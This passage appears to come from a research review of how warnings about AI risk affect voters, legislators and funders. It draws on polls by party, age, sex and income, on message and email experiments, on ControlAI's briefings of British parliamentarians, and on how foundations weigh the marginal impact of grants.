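All of these figures measure how concerned people are. Republicans may have grown less concerned because their leaders dismiss the danger, and The Pulse of NH notes that President Trump has called AI warnings a "hoax". But polls can't show whether he caused the change. They also can't show whether a warning would now persuade fewer Republicans, or more of them because more Republicans than Democrats remain unconcerned and could still be persuaded.

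Democrats and Republicans still agree on some priorities for AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar responses among supporters of both parties. They disagreed more about limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries. Neither party had a clear lead on trust in that poll, in which 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican advantage in a *New York Times*/Siena poll from the same month.

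### Policy support and question wording

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be more concerned than excited about AI (61% compared with 52%), but the parties gave similar answers on most safety measures.

| Measure | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
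| Guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 88% | 83% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it | 84% | 83% |
| Mandatory standards instead of no regulation | 82% | 77% |
| Formal review before release | 64% | 66% |
| Standards led by government instead of companies | 67% | 61% |
| National security testing by the government | 56% | 65% |
| Export controls | 61% | 72% |

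The survey is too small to support the institute's claim that partisan differences are negligible. About 340 Republicans took part. If as many Democrats did, the 5-point gap on the off switch has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the true gap could be as large as 12. According to one chart heading, every oversight measure tested has more than 65% support among Republicans, but the chart omits government-led standards (61%) and coordination with allies (49%).

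Republicans supported measures described in terms of security more than Democrats did. But these were different policies, and nobody compared a security argument with another argument for the same law, so the results don't show that security arguments persuade Republicans. The full question published by the AI Policy Institute (2026) describes the testing as something the federal government was already doing, so some Republicans may have been endorsing their own president's administration. Republicans also had more faith in the regulator before then. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found that 54% of them trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of all adults.

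Across eight questions about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% for national security testing to 78% for mandatory standards. The institute presents this as a test of wording, but part of the range must come from the policies themselves. Support also depended on the alternative offered. Respondents preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%.

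The clearest comparison concerns data centers. When the alternative was a local data center with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters supported a ban. Support was 38% when the alternative included safety rules and job protections. This 19-point difference is larger than any party gap in the survey, so a campaign that quotes support for a policy should also state the alternative voters were offered. The 86% who wanted an off switch were responding to an agree-or-disagree statement with no competing option.

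### Sex and age

Women are more worried about AI than men are, but the size of the gap depends on the question. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited. In the Wisconsin survey, 51% of women and 45% of men chose one of the top two options for the risk to society. Men's greater excitement may explain why the first gap is larger. *UK Compass*, based on a December 2025 survey by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, found that 25% of men and 13% of women in Britain were excited about AI, and that women were 10 points more likely to be concerned.

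None of these surveys tested whether women respond more than men to a warning. The closest result is from the Seismic message test, in which women rated messages about children especially highly, but those ratings measure preference rather than response.

Surveys disagree about which age group is more worried.

| Survey | Answer | Youngest group | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | More concerned than excited | 41% (18–34) | 73% (65+) |
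| *UK Compass*, December 2025 | Concerned about AI's future | 63% (18–24) | 78% (55+) |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | High risk to society | 57% (18–25) | 44% (65+) |
| The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | Bad for society | 65% (under 30) | 53% (40+) |

Young people may be both more enthusiastic and more anxious about AI. YouGov's May poll found young Americans more likely than older ones to expect economic gains that benefit everyone, but also more likely to fear for jobs they depend on. Asking people to weigh excitement against concern can hide that fear. In the AI Policy Institute survey, a third of voters under 35 were neutral or unsure.

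The way pollsters recruit people may also affect the results. The AI Policy Institute used online panels that anyone can join, while two American polls that chose people at random found more concern among the young. One was the AP-NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The other, a December 2025 poll reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, found voters under 30 more likely than those 65 and over to want a slower pace. A campaign in the United States therefore shouldn't assume that young people are relaxed about AI.

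Young people's concern is also rising quickly. Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year.

### Income and experience with AI

Trippenbach and colleagues report that people with lower incomes worry more about AI's negative effects. Richer people are also happier for the industry to grow. In the Wisconsin survey, 68% of people in households earning $200,000 or more supported industry funding for AI research, compared with 46% of those in households earning under $35,000.

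Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that support for regulating AI rose with income, education and age in a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries. People who distrust institutions may worry about a technology without expecting a regulator to help. If so, a warning could raise their concern without changing their support for a law, though nobody seems to have tested whether this varies by income.

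People who have used AI are more excited about it than those who haven't (31% compared with 11% in *UK Compass*). Using AI may make people more excited about it, or excited people may be more likely to try it. But familiarity doesn't remove worry. British university graduates were only somewhat less concerned than non-graduates (63% compared with 72%), and people in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulation.

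At least one study has tested whether experience affects how people respond. Battiston and colleagues asked participants factual questions, including how chatbots work, and found that the statements' effects did not differ significantly between people who knew more and people who knew less. The statements did push some groups toward the more extreme petitions, including people over 65 and people in jobs highly exposed to AI, but the researchers examined many traits, so this may be due to chance.

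### Country

Lundgren and Tallberg's December 2025 survey included an experiment on what people want from AI regulation. Participants compared pairs of proposals whose features varied at random. A proposal could aim for safety or innovation, put the government or technology firms in charge, and work nationally or internationally. Overall, people chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much.

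| Country | Aim | Who is in charge | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
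| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

Because the features varied at random, these results show how people in each country react to a proposal, which ordinary polls can't. They can help a campaign decide what to ask for. An appeal for an international agreement, for example, starts with an advantage in Germany but not in the United States. But the experiment didn't show anyone a warning, so it can't tell us whether the same warning would affect Germans more than Americans. Battiston and colleagues did show people arguments in their experiment, and Americans, Germans and Italians responded alike.

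Left-right ideology didn't change which features people preferred. People with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs cared less about safety than others did, and more about having the government in charge.

### The Seismic segments

Some researchers group people by their attitudes because they think traits such as age and party are too crude. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 60% of respondents worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, while 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. But respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment.

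To find its audiences, the team asked fifteen questions, each with a scale between two opposed statements. Some of the answers overlapped. For example, people who expect AI to damage the economy may also expect it to damage their own prospects. The team therefore used principal component analysis, which combines the answers into new scores. The first score is the weighted sum of answers on which people differ most, and each later score captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first three accounted for 49% of the variation.

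The team then used a method that models the public as overlapping groups of people with similar scores. It estimates how scores are distributed within each group, then the probability that a given person belongs to it. The team assigned each person to their most probable group. They chose twenty groups using a formula that rewards a good fit and penalizes complexity.

The twenty clusters may represent fewer than twenty kinds of people, because the method assumes that each cluster is bell-shaped and may split one lopsided group into several. With about 10,000 participants, the average cluster has about 500 people, or 100 per country.

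The team judged five clusters promising because their members were more worried about some aspect of AI or thought their jobs were more exposed to it, and were also more likely to take civic action. Two stand out in its analysis.

- Tech-Positive Urbanites (about 20.2 million people across the five countries) are educated, keen users of AI who join protests more often than average. They are twice as likely as other people to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job.
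- World Guardians (about 31.2 million) are slightly older, more affluent and socially progressive. They worry less about their own jobs than about society, and 60% think there is too little regulation of AI.

The survey doesn't support Trippenbach and colleagues' description of these two segments as "particularly receptive" to messages about everyday harms. The team chose the clusters for their high levels of concern and activism, which don't measure how people respond to messages. It tested its messages four months later on a separate American sample and reported no results by segment, so nobody has measured how a Tech-Positive Urbanite reacts to a message about jobs.

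Messages may even have the least effect on the people who are already most worried and active. Suppose 30% of World Guardians would sign a petition without any message and 33% would sign after reading a leaflet, while in a less active cluster the leaflet raises the share from 5% to 15%. A campaign that used the segmentation to choose its audience would send the leaflets to the World Guardians and gain 3 extra signatures per hundred leaflets instead of 10. Battiston and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their pessimistic statement raised concern about jobs mostly among optimists.

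A campaign looking for volunteers has a better reason to use these segments, because it needs people who already care and are willing to act, and it may not have to change their minds. It should still check whether its message brings in people who wouldn't have joined anyway.

Other studies have the same problem. *UK Compass* sorts the British public into six "mindsets" and claims that they predict message response better than any demographic trait. Unlike the Seismic survey, it included a dial test of messages. But the mindsets are partly based on how concerned people are about AI, and concerned people will tend to give higher ratings to messages about controlling it. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, say their model can identify the segments "most responsive to AI policy initiatives". They built it from a 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people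 in Germany, which included no messages.

### Favorite themes in each subgroup

The Seismic message test compares audiences more directly, although it measured which messages people preferred. Messages about jobs ranked first overall and those about extinction ranked last, but some groups liked particular themes more than other groups did.

| Group | Theme it favored |
|---|---|
| Trump voters and the oldest participants | Weapons of mass destruction |
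| Ages 25 to 34 | Inequality |
| Ages 35 to 44 | Mental health |
| Women | Children |

These results probably mean that a group liked a theme more than other groups did, because Trippenbach and colleagues also say that messages about jobs and children beat those about more abstract themes in every group. If so, a 30-year-old may like messages about inequality more than her parents do and still prefer messages about jobs.

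The samples are also small. People aged 25 to 34 make up less than a fifth of American adults, so probably fewer than 200 of them took the test, and a percentage for that group could easily be off by 7 points. Some of the apparent favorites may be due to chance. The result for Trump voters is more believable than the others because Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's survey were also keener on security measures. But that survey was about policies, and neither study shows that a warning about weapons changes more minds among Trump voters than a warning about jobs.

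## What moves policymakers

A voter who reads a warning about AI only has to form an opinion, but a legislator also has to consider whether constituents care, whether the party objects and what to do next. The largest experiment on legislators and AI measured whether they paid attention to a message, which is easier to measure than whether it changes their position.

### The demands on a legislator

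British parliamentarians have little time to spend on AI risk, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025). García Martínez briefs them for ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A member of the House of Commons (MP) usually has three to five staff, many working mainly on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. About 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot now and then. Their aides knew slightly more and often wanted to learn, but lacked the time.

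A message to a legislator may first have to convince an aide that the legislator should see it, and then convince the legislator to act on it. A long technical report can fail to get past the aide even if it would have persuaded the legislator.

Senninger and Seeberg, in *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?*, list four kinds of information that may matter to politicians: public concern, the attention that rival parties give a problem, news stories and statistics. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that American state legislators respond to both constituents and national politicians when they choose issues, and that politically engaged partisans in their states have more influence. García Martínez brings polls and newspaper articles to her meetings as signs of public interest, and parliamentarians often ask to keep the articles.

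Legislators also have powers that voters lack, such as questioning ministers, proposing amendments and holding hearings. But they need more than worry to know which power to use. A legislator knows whom to call when a town has too few buses, but the next step is much less obvious when a company might build a machine it can't control.

An unspoken belief can also keep a warning from persuading someone. One parliamentarian told García Martínez that if an AI system posed unacceptable risks, the company's board would stop it. A more frightening description of the system would do little to persuade someone who believes that. She recommends asking whether boards always prevent harm.

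### Do politicians think differently?

Experiments on the public are of little use for understanding politicians if the two groups reason very differently. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences between them. Where elites do hold different opinions, it is often because they differ in traits such as education, age and sex, rather than because experience of power has changed how they think.

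Framing also affects politicians. In experiments published in 2018, Sheffer and colleagues found that the wording of a choice strongly affected how willing sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were to take risks, as it had for the students in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Politicians were also more inclined than citizens to stick with a failing project and to prefer whichever policy the researchers described as the status quo.

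A campaign could try to use that preference by presenting an AI law as an extension of existing practice. García Martínez already makes a similar argument when she points out that engineers must show a bridge can bear its load and drug companies must test medicines before selling them. Nobody appears to have tested whether this argument persuades legislators better than a call for new rules does.

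Politicians also engage in motivated reasoning, interpreting evidence to fit what they already believe. Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) gave 954 Danish politicians information to interpret, some of which contradicted their prior attitudes. Those attitudes biased their interpretations, and giving them more evidence increased the bias.

That result seems to conflict with O'Keefe and Hoeken's finding that more evidence usually makes a message more persuasive. Both can be true if evidence persuades undecided people but gives committed people more to argue with.

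### The email experiment

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested messages on legislators in their ordinary work. In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. The emails invited legislators to a webinar on AI policy, and the researchers randomly assigned each office one of three kinds of content.

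| Content | What the email offered |
|---|---|
| Narrative | A story, such as growing competition between the United States and China, or the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition |
| Expert information | Neutral facts about AI, with a fact sheet |
| Control | Background on the think tank, with a link to its website |

Schiff and Schiff also varied the frame, so there were six emails in all. One frame stressed economic and technological competition, and the other stressed ethical and social implications. They then recorded whether offices clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it.

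Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and narratives raised it by 34%. (Schiff and Schiff's summary for a London School of Economics blog gives 30% for narratives.) These are relative increases. If 10% of offices had engaged with the control email, 12.8% would have engaged with the expert information and 13.4% with the narrative. With about 2,400 offices in each group, the standard error of that 0.6-point difference would be about 1 percentage point. The difference could easily be chance, so the results don't show that narratives raise engagement more than expert information does.

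The ethical frame did as well as the economic one in both parties, which is evidence against the assumption that legislators care only about growth and China. However, the experiment could have missed a small advantage for either frame. If about 12% of offices engaged overall, it would have missed a true difference of 1 percentage point about three times out of four.

Offices in legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more, as did offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma in the first result, because legislatures with the least information may need it most. Neither factor was randomized, so other differences between states could explain both patterns.

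Part of the advantage over the control email may also come from the links themselves, since a story about a mistaken arrest is more inviting than an organization's home page, whether or not it makes anyone care about AI policy. The person who clicked may have been an aide looking for something to forward, or an intern. The experiment shows that both stories and facts can get an office's attention, but not that either changed a legislator's beliefs or votes. Neither frame was about existential risk.

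### From attention to a position

A message that gets attention can still lose support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) reported that stories about early childcare can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. Advocates often tell each other to lead with a story, and the email experiment suggests that this gets clicks no less often than leading with facts. They would need a separate test to learn whether a particular story wins support for a bill.

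In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes an experiment in a Southern state legislature that tested how briefings affect legislators' positions on bills. He worked for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, and prepared briefings on 16 real bills. He then met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four bills he had picked at random.

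Zelizer had briefed a legislator on a bill in about 300 cases and had not in about 900. The same legislators appear in both groups, so the comparison isn't distorted if those who agree to a meeting are unusually open to persuasion. The center presents the findings as an optimistic account of lawmakers. In his dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018), he also studied how staff briefings, cues from colleagues, and group discussion influence legislators' positions.

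Lobbyists have had less success. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) ran four field experiments in two state legislatures and found no effect. One possible reason is that Zelizer's first briefings came from inside the legislature, whereas legislators may expect a lobbyist to leave out inconvenient facts. An AI safety group is also an outsider, so the lobbying experiments are probably the closer comparison. If the group's subject is new to most legislators, though, they may have fewer fixed opinions for a briefing to overcome.

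### Innovation, competition and ethics

The two frames in the email experiment came from a longer-running debate over what AI policy is about. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, divides the American debate into an innovation frame about economic growth, a competition frame about losing a technological race to China, and an ethics frame about issues such as bias, privacy and accountability. He searched for the three frames by keyword in 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019.

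He then checked whether Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did. The table shows how far congressional tweets rose above their usual level when public tweets rose by one standard deviation.

| Subject of the tweets | Rise in Congress's tweets | *P* |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 20% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 13% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 4% | 0.733 |

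Schiff concludes that the public influences Congress when it talks about innovation but not when it talks about ethics. The figures don't establish that contrast. Only the result for innovation is statistically significant, but the two results differ by 7 points with a standard error of about 12 points, as implied by the published *P*-values, so the true influence could be the same for both.

The data are also correlational, as Schiff acknowledges, so a news event could have prompted both groups to tweet. People who put #AI in their tweets are an unusual sample of the public, since many of them probably worked in technology or sold it.

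During those three years, the share of congressional tweets about AI that discussed ethics rose from almost nothing to about half, overtaking innovation, while the share about competition rose from almost nothing to about a quarter. Among the public's tweets, the share about ethics rose only from 5% or 6% to 8%, so something other than public tweeting probably brought the subject to Congress. *Looking through a policy window* credits advocates of AI ethics with remarkable success in gaining attention, but finds that federal policy added their concerns to a traditional strategy built on economic and geopolitical goals. In a later interview, the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, the researcher Heonuk Ha describes a boom in congressional AI bills on subjects from innovation and security to data governance and health care.

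A frame can also determine who opposes a bill. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, traced the debates over AI laws in three states.

| Law | Main concern in the debate | What the law did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Transparency | Opened documents about software for pretrial decisions to the public | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Transparency and privacy | Made employers tell applicants that AI would review their video interviews, and get consent | Support from both parties |
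| Illinois, 2021 | Racial bias | Made some employers report the race of applicants and hires | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021 | Discrimination | Made insurers test their systems and report the results | Party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022 | Several risks, including discrimination | Paused purchases of facial recognition by police and schools | Support from both parties |

In Idaho, supporters of the bill first argued that the software could be racially biased. Opponents denied that there was a problem, and the defense attorneys' association called it theoretical compared with the unfairness of the existing bail system. The Republican sponsor then argued instead that nobody could see how the software weighed each fact about a defendant. The bill passed without a dissenting vote.

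Jacobson and colleagues infer that AI laws attract both parties when legislators see the issue as a new problem, such as software that nobody can inspect, and divide them when legislators see it as part of an old dispute, such as racial justice. This pattern would help campaigns about loss of control, because neither party has a traditional position on machines that resist shutdown.

But the laws changed along with the arguments. Idaho's legislators removed a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and the Illinois law of 2021 asked more of employers than the law of 2019. Some legislators may have objected to the requirements rather than to how supporters described them. The speakers also differed. Six academics supported Colorado's facial recognition bill, whereas none had testified on the insurance bill. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only laws that passed, so they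 can't compare these arguments with those that accompanied failed bills.

A survey of 129 state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022 suggests that the choice of policy matters at least as much as how the risk is described. The social and ethical risks of AI were a major concern for 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans, but 67% of Democrats preferred formal regulation to looser oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, and fewer than 50 of the respondents were Democrats, so the real gap in concern could be 15 points or more.

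Republicans and Democrats both ranked academics as the second most important group to listen to on AI's ethical and social implications. On AI policy in general, Republicans gave private companies much more weight than Democrats did. These results are a reason to try a professor as the speaker when a campaign needs votes from both parties, though they aren't evidence that professors persuade either party.

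### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

A larger study found the same pattern among local politicians. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and a separate sample of 504 in May and June 2023, about six months before and six months after the release of ChatGPT.

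| Agreed that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Support rose more among Republicans than among Democrats, but the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' model. Support among Democrats also had less room to rise. Because each survey had different respondents, nobody can tell how many officials changed their minds.

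Over the same year, Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in officials' expectations about AI's effects on jobs, surveillance, war, democracy and other areas. This is the reverse of the experiments on the public, in which reading about dangers changed beliefs about AI far more than support for regulation. Perhaps ChatGPT made AI seem like an immediate concern to officials, so that harms they already expected now seemed to need a law. But many other things happened that year, and officials may have followed their parties or the news.

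The surveys did find widespread worry. Across both years, 83% of respondents expected AI to increase surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation and 56% thought AI would make war between great powers more likely. Democrats and Republicans differed less on these effects than on what to do about them. They disagreed about regulation in general and about most of the specific policies, including rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair.

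More than half of the officials (54%) said they wouldn't feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make any in the next few years. An official with both views has little reason to read a briefing. A campaign might do better to begin with a decision the official will soon face, such as whether to buy software for the police, than with AI in general.

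These results describe local politicians in 2022 and 2023, and Hatz and colleagues warn that they may not apply to state or federal legislators. The results are also old for this subject. Since then, the public has begun to divide by party, and politicians have had three more years to use AI, hear from lobbyists and learn what their leaders think.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI gives British parliamentarians a much starker message than the emails in the 2021 experiment did. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she held 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126, and the other 14 were with staff only. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

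She asked each parliamentarian to support a statement of three short paragraphs. It first notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then praises specialized AI for helping science and medicine, warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

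When ControlAI first showed this text to some MPs and staff, they predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". But more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026, and 125 had signed by May 5, including 93 at Westminster, according to an evaluation lgonza co-wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum. These insiders were wrong, and campaign professionals did no better when Broockman and colleagues asked them which messages would persuade the public.

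The signatures show that the word doesn't put off every politician, but not whether it helps, because ControlAI didn't offer a random half of parliamentarians a version without it. A statement about "catastrophic risks" might have won more signatures or fewer.

The text is also easier to sign than the word "extinction" suggests. Read literally, it says only that experts have warned of extinction, which anyone can check, so a nervous MP can sign without personally predicting it. The second paragraph adds arguments about economic benefits and security, and the request is for something the government had already promised. Any of these could have won over a parliamentarian who would have refused to sign the warning alone.

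The opening sentence reflects García Martínez's extensive experience of what works in meetings. If she says that AI poses an extinction risk, listeners ask her to prove it. If she shows them the *Statement on AI Risk* and its signatories, they often want to know why the people building the technology are so worried. When parliamentarians suspect that company heads are exaggerating to attract investors, she mentions Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and employees who were willing to give up valuable shares. Her advice is sensible, and ControlAI could test it by leaving the names out of some meetings.

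### Who signed, and who would have signed anyway

The evaluation reports that about 48.5% of the politicians ControlAI briefed later signed. This figure excludes politicians who already supported the cause before their meeting and those who signed without one. Even if it covered all of the roughly 160 meetings, they would account for only about 78 of the 125 signatures. The others presumably signed by email or before their briefing. ControlAI's supporters had also sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, to which the evaluation attributes about 5 to 10 signatures.

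The 48.5% signing rate among people who accepted a meeting includes any who would have signed without one, so it doesn't measure the meeting's effect. Suppose a campaign emails 1,000 politicians, 160 agree to a briefing and 78 of those sign. That is 49% of those briefed but about 8% of those emailed. If 60 of the 78 would have signed after reading the statement alone, the briefings persuaded 18 people, or 11% of those who attended. ControlAI's records are not enough to tell whether almost none or almost all of its signatories would have signed without a briefing.

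The rate had been one in three in May 2025. García Martínez attributes the growth in support partly to social proof, since politicians find it safer to sign once trusted colleagues have. After the first 40 to 50 signatures, supporters began to introduce her to others and meetings became easier to get. Her account is plausible, but people who come through a friend's introduction may also be more sympathetic to begin with. She says support also grew because harms such as sexualized deepfakes had become harder to ignore and AI was visibly advancing.

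ControlAI could separate these causes by randomly choosing half of the politicians who accept a meeting to brief immediately, and briefing the rest three months later. Just before the second round of briefings, it would compare how many in each group had signed. If supporters persuade colleagues in the waiting group to sign in the meantime, the comparison will understate the briefings' effect.

The evaluation instead compares ControlAI with eight earlier British campaigns. It concludes that ControlAI's recruitment is the fastest or close to it. This ranking depends on who is counted. The table uses the evaluation's figures for the three campaigns most like ControlAI's in collecting names at Westminster.

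| Campaign | Support | Time | Signatories a year | MPs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 | About 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 Lords | About 5.5 years | 45 | About 35 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the European Union | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |

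ControlAI recruited parliamentarians of all kinds about twice as fast as Zero Hour, but it recruited MPs at about the same rate. The People's Pledge and the Big Ask recruited MPs faster, though their task was easier in some ways. Polls already showed majority support for a referendum when the People's Pledge began, and MPs supported the Big Ask by signing a parliamentary motion, which commits them to little. ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament, no contacts there and an issue that few politicians had heard of. It wasn't clearly the fastest of the four campaigns, but its record is impressive for a new cause.

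The evaluators belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI commented on a draft and supplied much of the data. The evaluators disclose all this and invite criticism. The conflict of interest matters little for the number of signatures, since a politician who had not signed could object. It matters more for the conversion rate, because outsiders don't know whom ControlAI met. It matters most for the conclusion that funding ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk. Recruiting politicians quickly is cost-effective only if their signatures lead to laws that make AI safer, and a comparison of recruitment speeds can't show whether they do.

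Most of the signatories were not people who decide government policy. According to the evaluation, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered others by almost nine to one.

Some supporters have done more than sign. They have raised superintelligence in two House of Lords debates, and in March 2026 a group of 11 MPs from three parties proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. The House of Commons had not considered it when the evaluation appeared. These actions are stronger evidence of commitment than signatures, though some of the MPs may already have been interested in AI.

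### Giving legislators something to do

Halfway through one of García Martínez's explanations, a parliamentarian interrupted to ask what they could do about it, and complained of going home "very aware" with no idea how to act. García Martínez has since mentioned possible next steps earlier in her briefings. The health trials support this change, since fear appeals worked better when they included an effective response. A legislator can more easily believe that a response will have some effect than a voter can, because a single amendment or question to a minister goes on the public record even if it changes nothing else.

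A vague appeal to "take AI risk seriously" wastes this advantage. A campaign could instead name the bill, the clause and the date of the vote, or suggest a question to put to a minister. The request should also be within the legislator's power. A member of the Scottish Parliament can't amend a bill at Westminster, but can raise the issue in Edinburgh or speak to a colleague in London.

This lesson rests on one advocate's experience, but it would be cheap to test. A campaign could send the same warning to all 650 MPs and include a specific request in the messages to a random half. Parliament publishes questions, speeches and the names of MPs who back amendments, so researchers could see who acted without relying on stated intentions. With only 650 MPs, though, they could reliably detect only a large effect. If 7% would act after a general appeal, a specific request would have to roughly double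 that share.

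## What is known about funders

A retired teacher answering a fundraising letter decides very differently from a foundation that gives away $1 billion a year. Researchers have run many experiments on individual donors but hardly any on foundations.

### How each kind of funder decides

A small donor usually reads a single appeal and decides within minutes, without checking the charity's accounts or asking who else is giving.

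Wealthy individuals often rely on advisers such as Longview Philanthropy. According to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest of AI safety funders, Longview designs giving strategies for major donors and moves most of its money by recommending grants to them. An applicant has to persuade the adviser with an argument the adviser can repeat to the donor, much as a briefing may have to get past an aide before it reaches a legislator.

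Private foundations employ staff to find and investigate possible grants. The largest in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance asked applicants to start with an expression of interest, due by January 25, 2026. But the foundation usually finds its grants through its own research, so many recipients may never have responded to a request for proposals.

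Coefficient Giving's grant review can be quick. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says that a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The foundation approved $10 million for an institute 12 days after the first conversation. The institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, has a Fields Medal, one of the top prizes in mathematics, so other applicants can't count on the same speed.

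Government funders often publish a call and judge every application by the same criteria. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, write that government agencies and private foundations increasingly require evaluation plans, cost-effectiveness estimates or logic models (outlines of how the spending should lead to the intended result).

A funder can also set the framing in its public call, before anyone applies. In 2026, Coefficient Giving offered $10 million to $30 million for work on AI and global health. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) told researchers that the call was not an "AI for good" call for new tools to improve particular health outcomes. An applicant would therefore have gained little from a moving story about an app that detects tuberculosis.

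### From an emotional response to marginal impact

The invented letter to a foundation officer was a request for $400,000 to pay three researchers for a year, and it opened with a warning that humanity could lose control of its future. If the officer already believes that, she learns nothing from the warning. She needs to know the grant's marginal impact, which is the difference between what will happen if she funds the work and what would happen if she didn't.

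Suppose a funder rates a team's research at 100 points on a scale of risk reduced, and sees a 60% chance that another funder would pay for it if she refused. If the other funder would have paid, her grant frees that money for a project worth, say, 70 points. The expected marginal impact of her grant is therefore 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 70, or 82 points. If she could instead support a 90-point project that nobody else would fund, she should choose it, even though the team's research is more valuable.

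Suppose a grantmaker is choosing between two AI projects and prefers the first. The applicant for the second then convinces her that loss of control is twice as likely as she thought. If both projects reduce that risk, both become twice as valuable, and she still chooses the first. A frightening message might persuade a foundation to move money from malaria to AI, but it won't necessarily help anyone choose between two AI projects.

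Donors sometimes explain their reasoning in public on Manifund, a platform where people post projects and others comment on them. Michael Dickens liked the AI Safety and Governance Fund's plan to test messages because he thought that regulation was the most promising way to reduce AI risk and that campaigners had little data on how to argue for it. He also thought that the founder had a good record and that the project could achieve its goal with little money. Another funder had made a small grant and might give more, but Dickens noted that it might not, and he didn't mind if his money partly replaced that funder's.

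None of these reasons is about how terrible extinction would be. Another commenter simply trusted the founder, who had changed her mind on many topics. Two comments are too few to show how donors generally decide, but the reasoning in the first is close to the officer's calculation. The ControlAI evaluation made a similar case to funders by comparing the group's recruitment with that of other campaigns.

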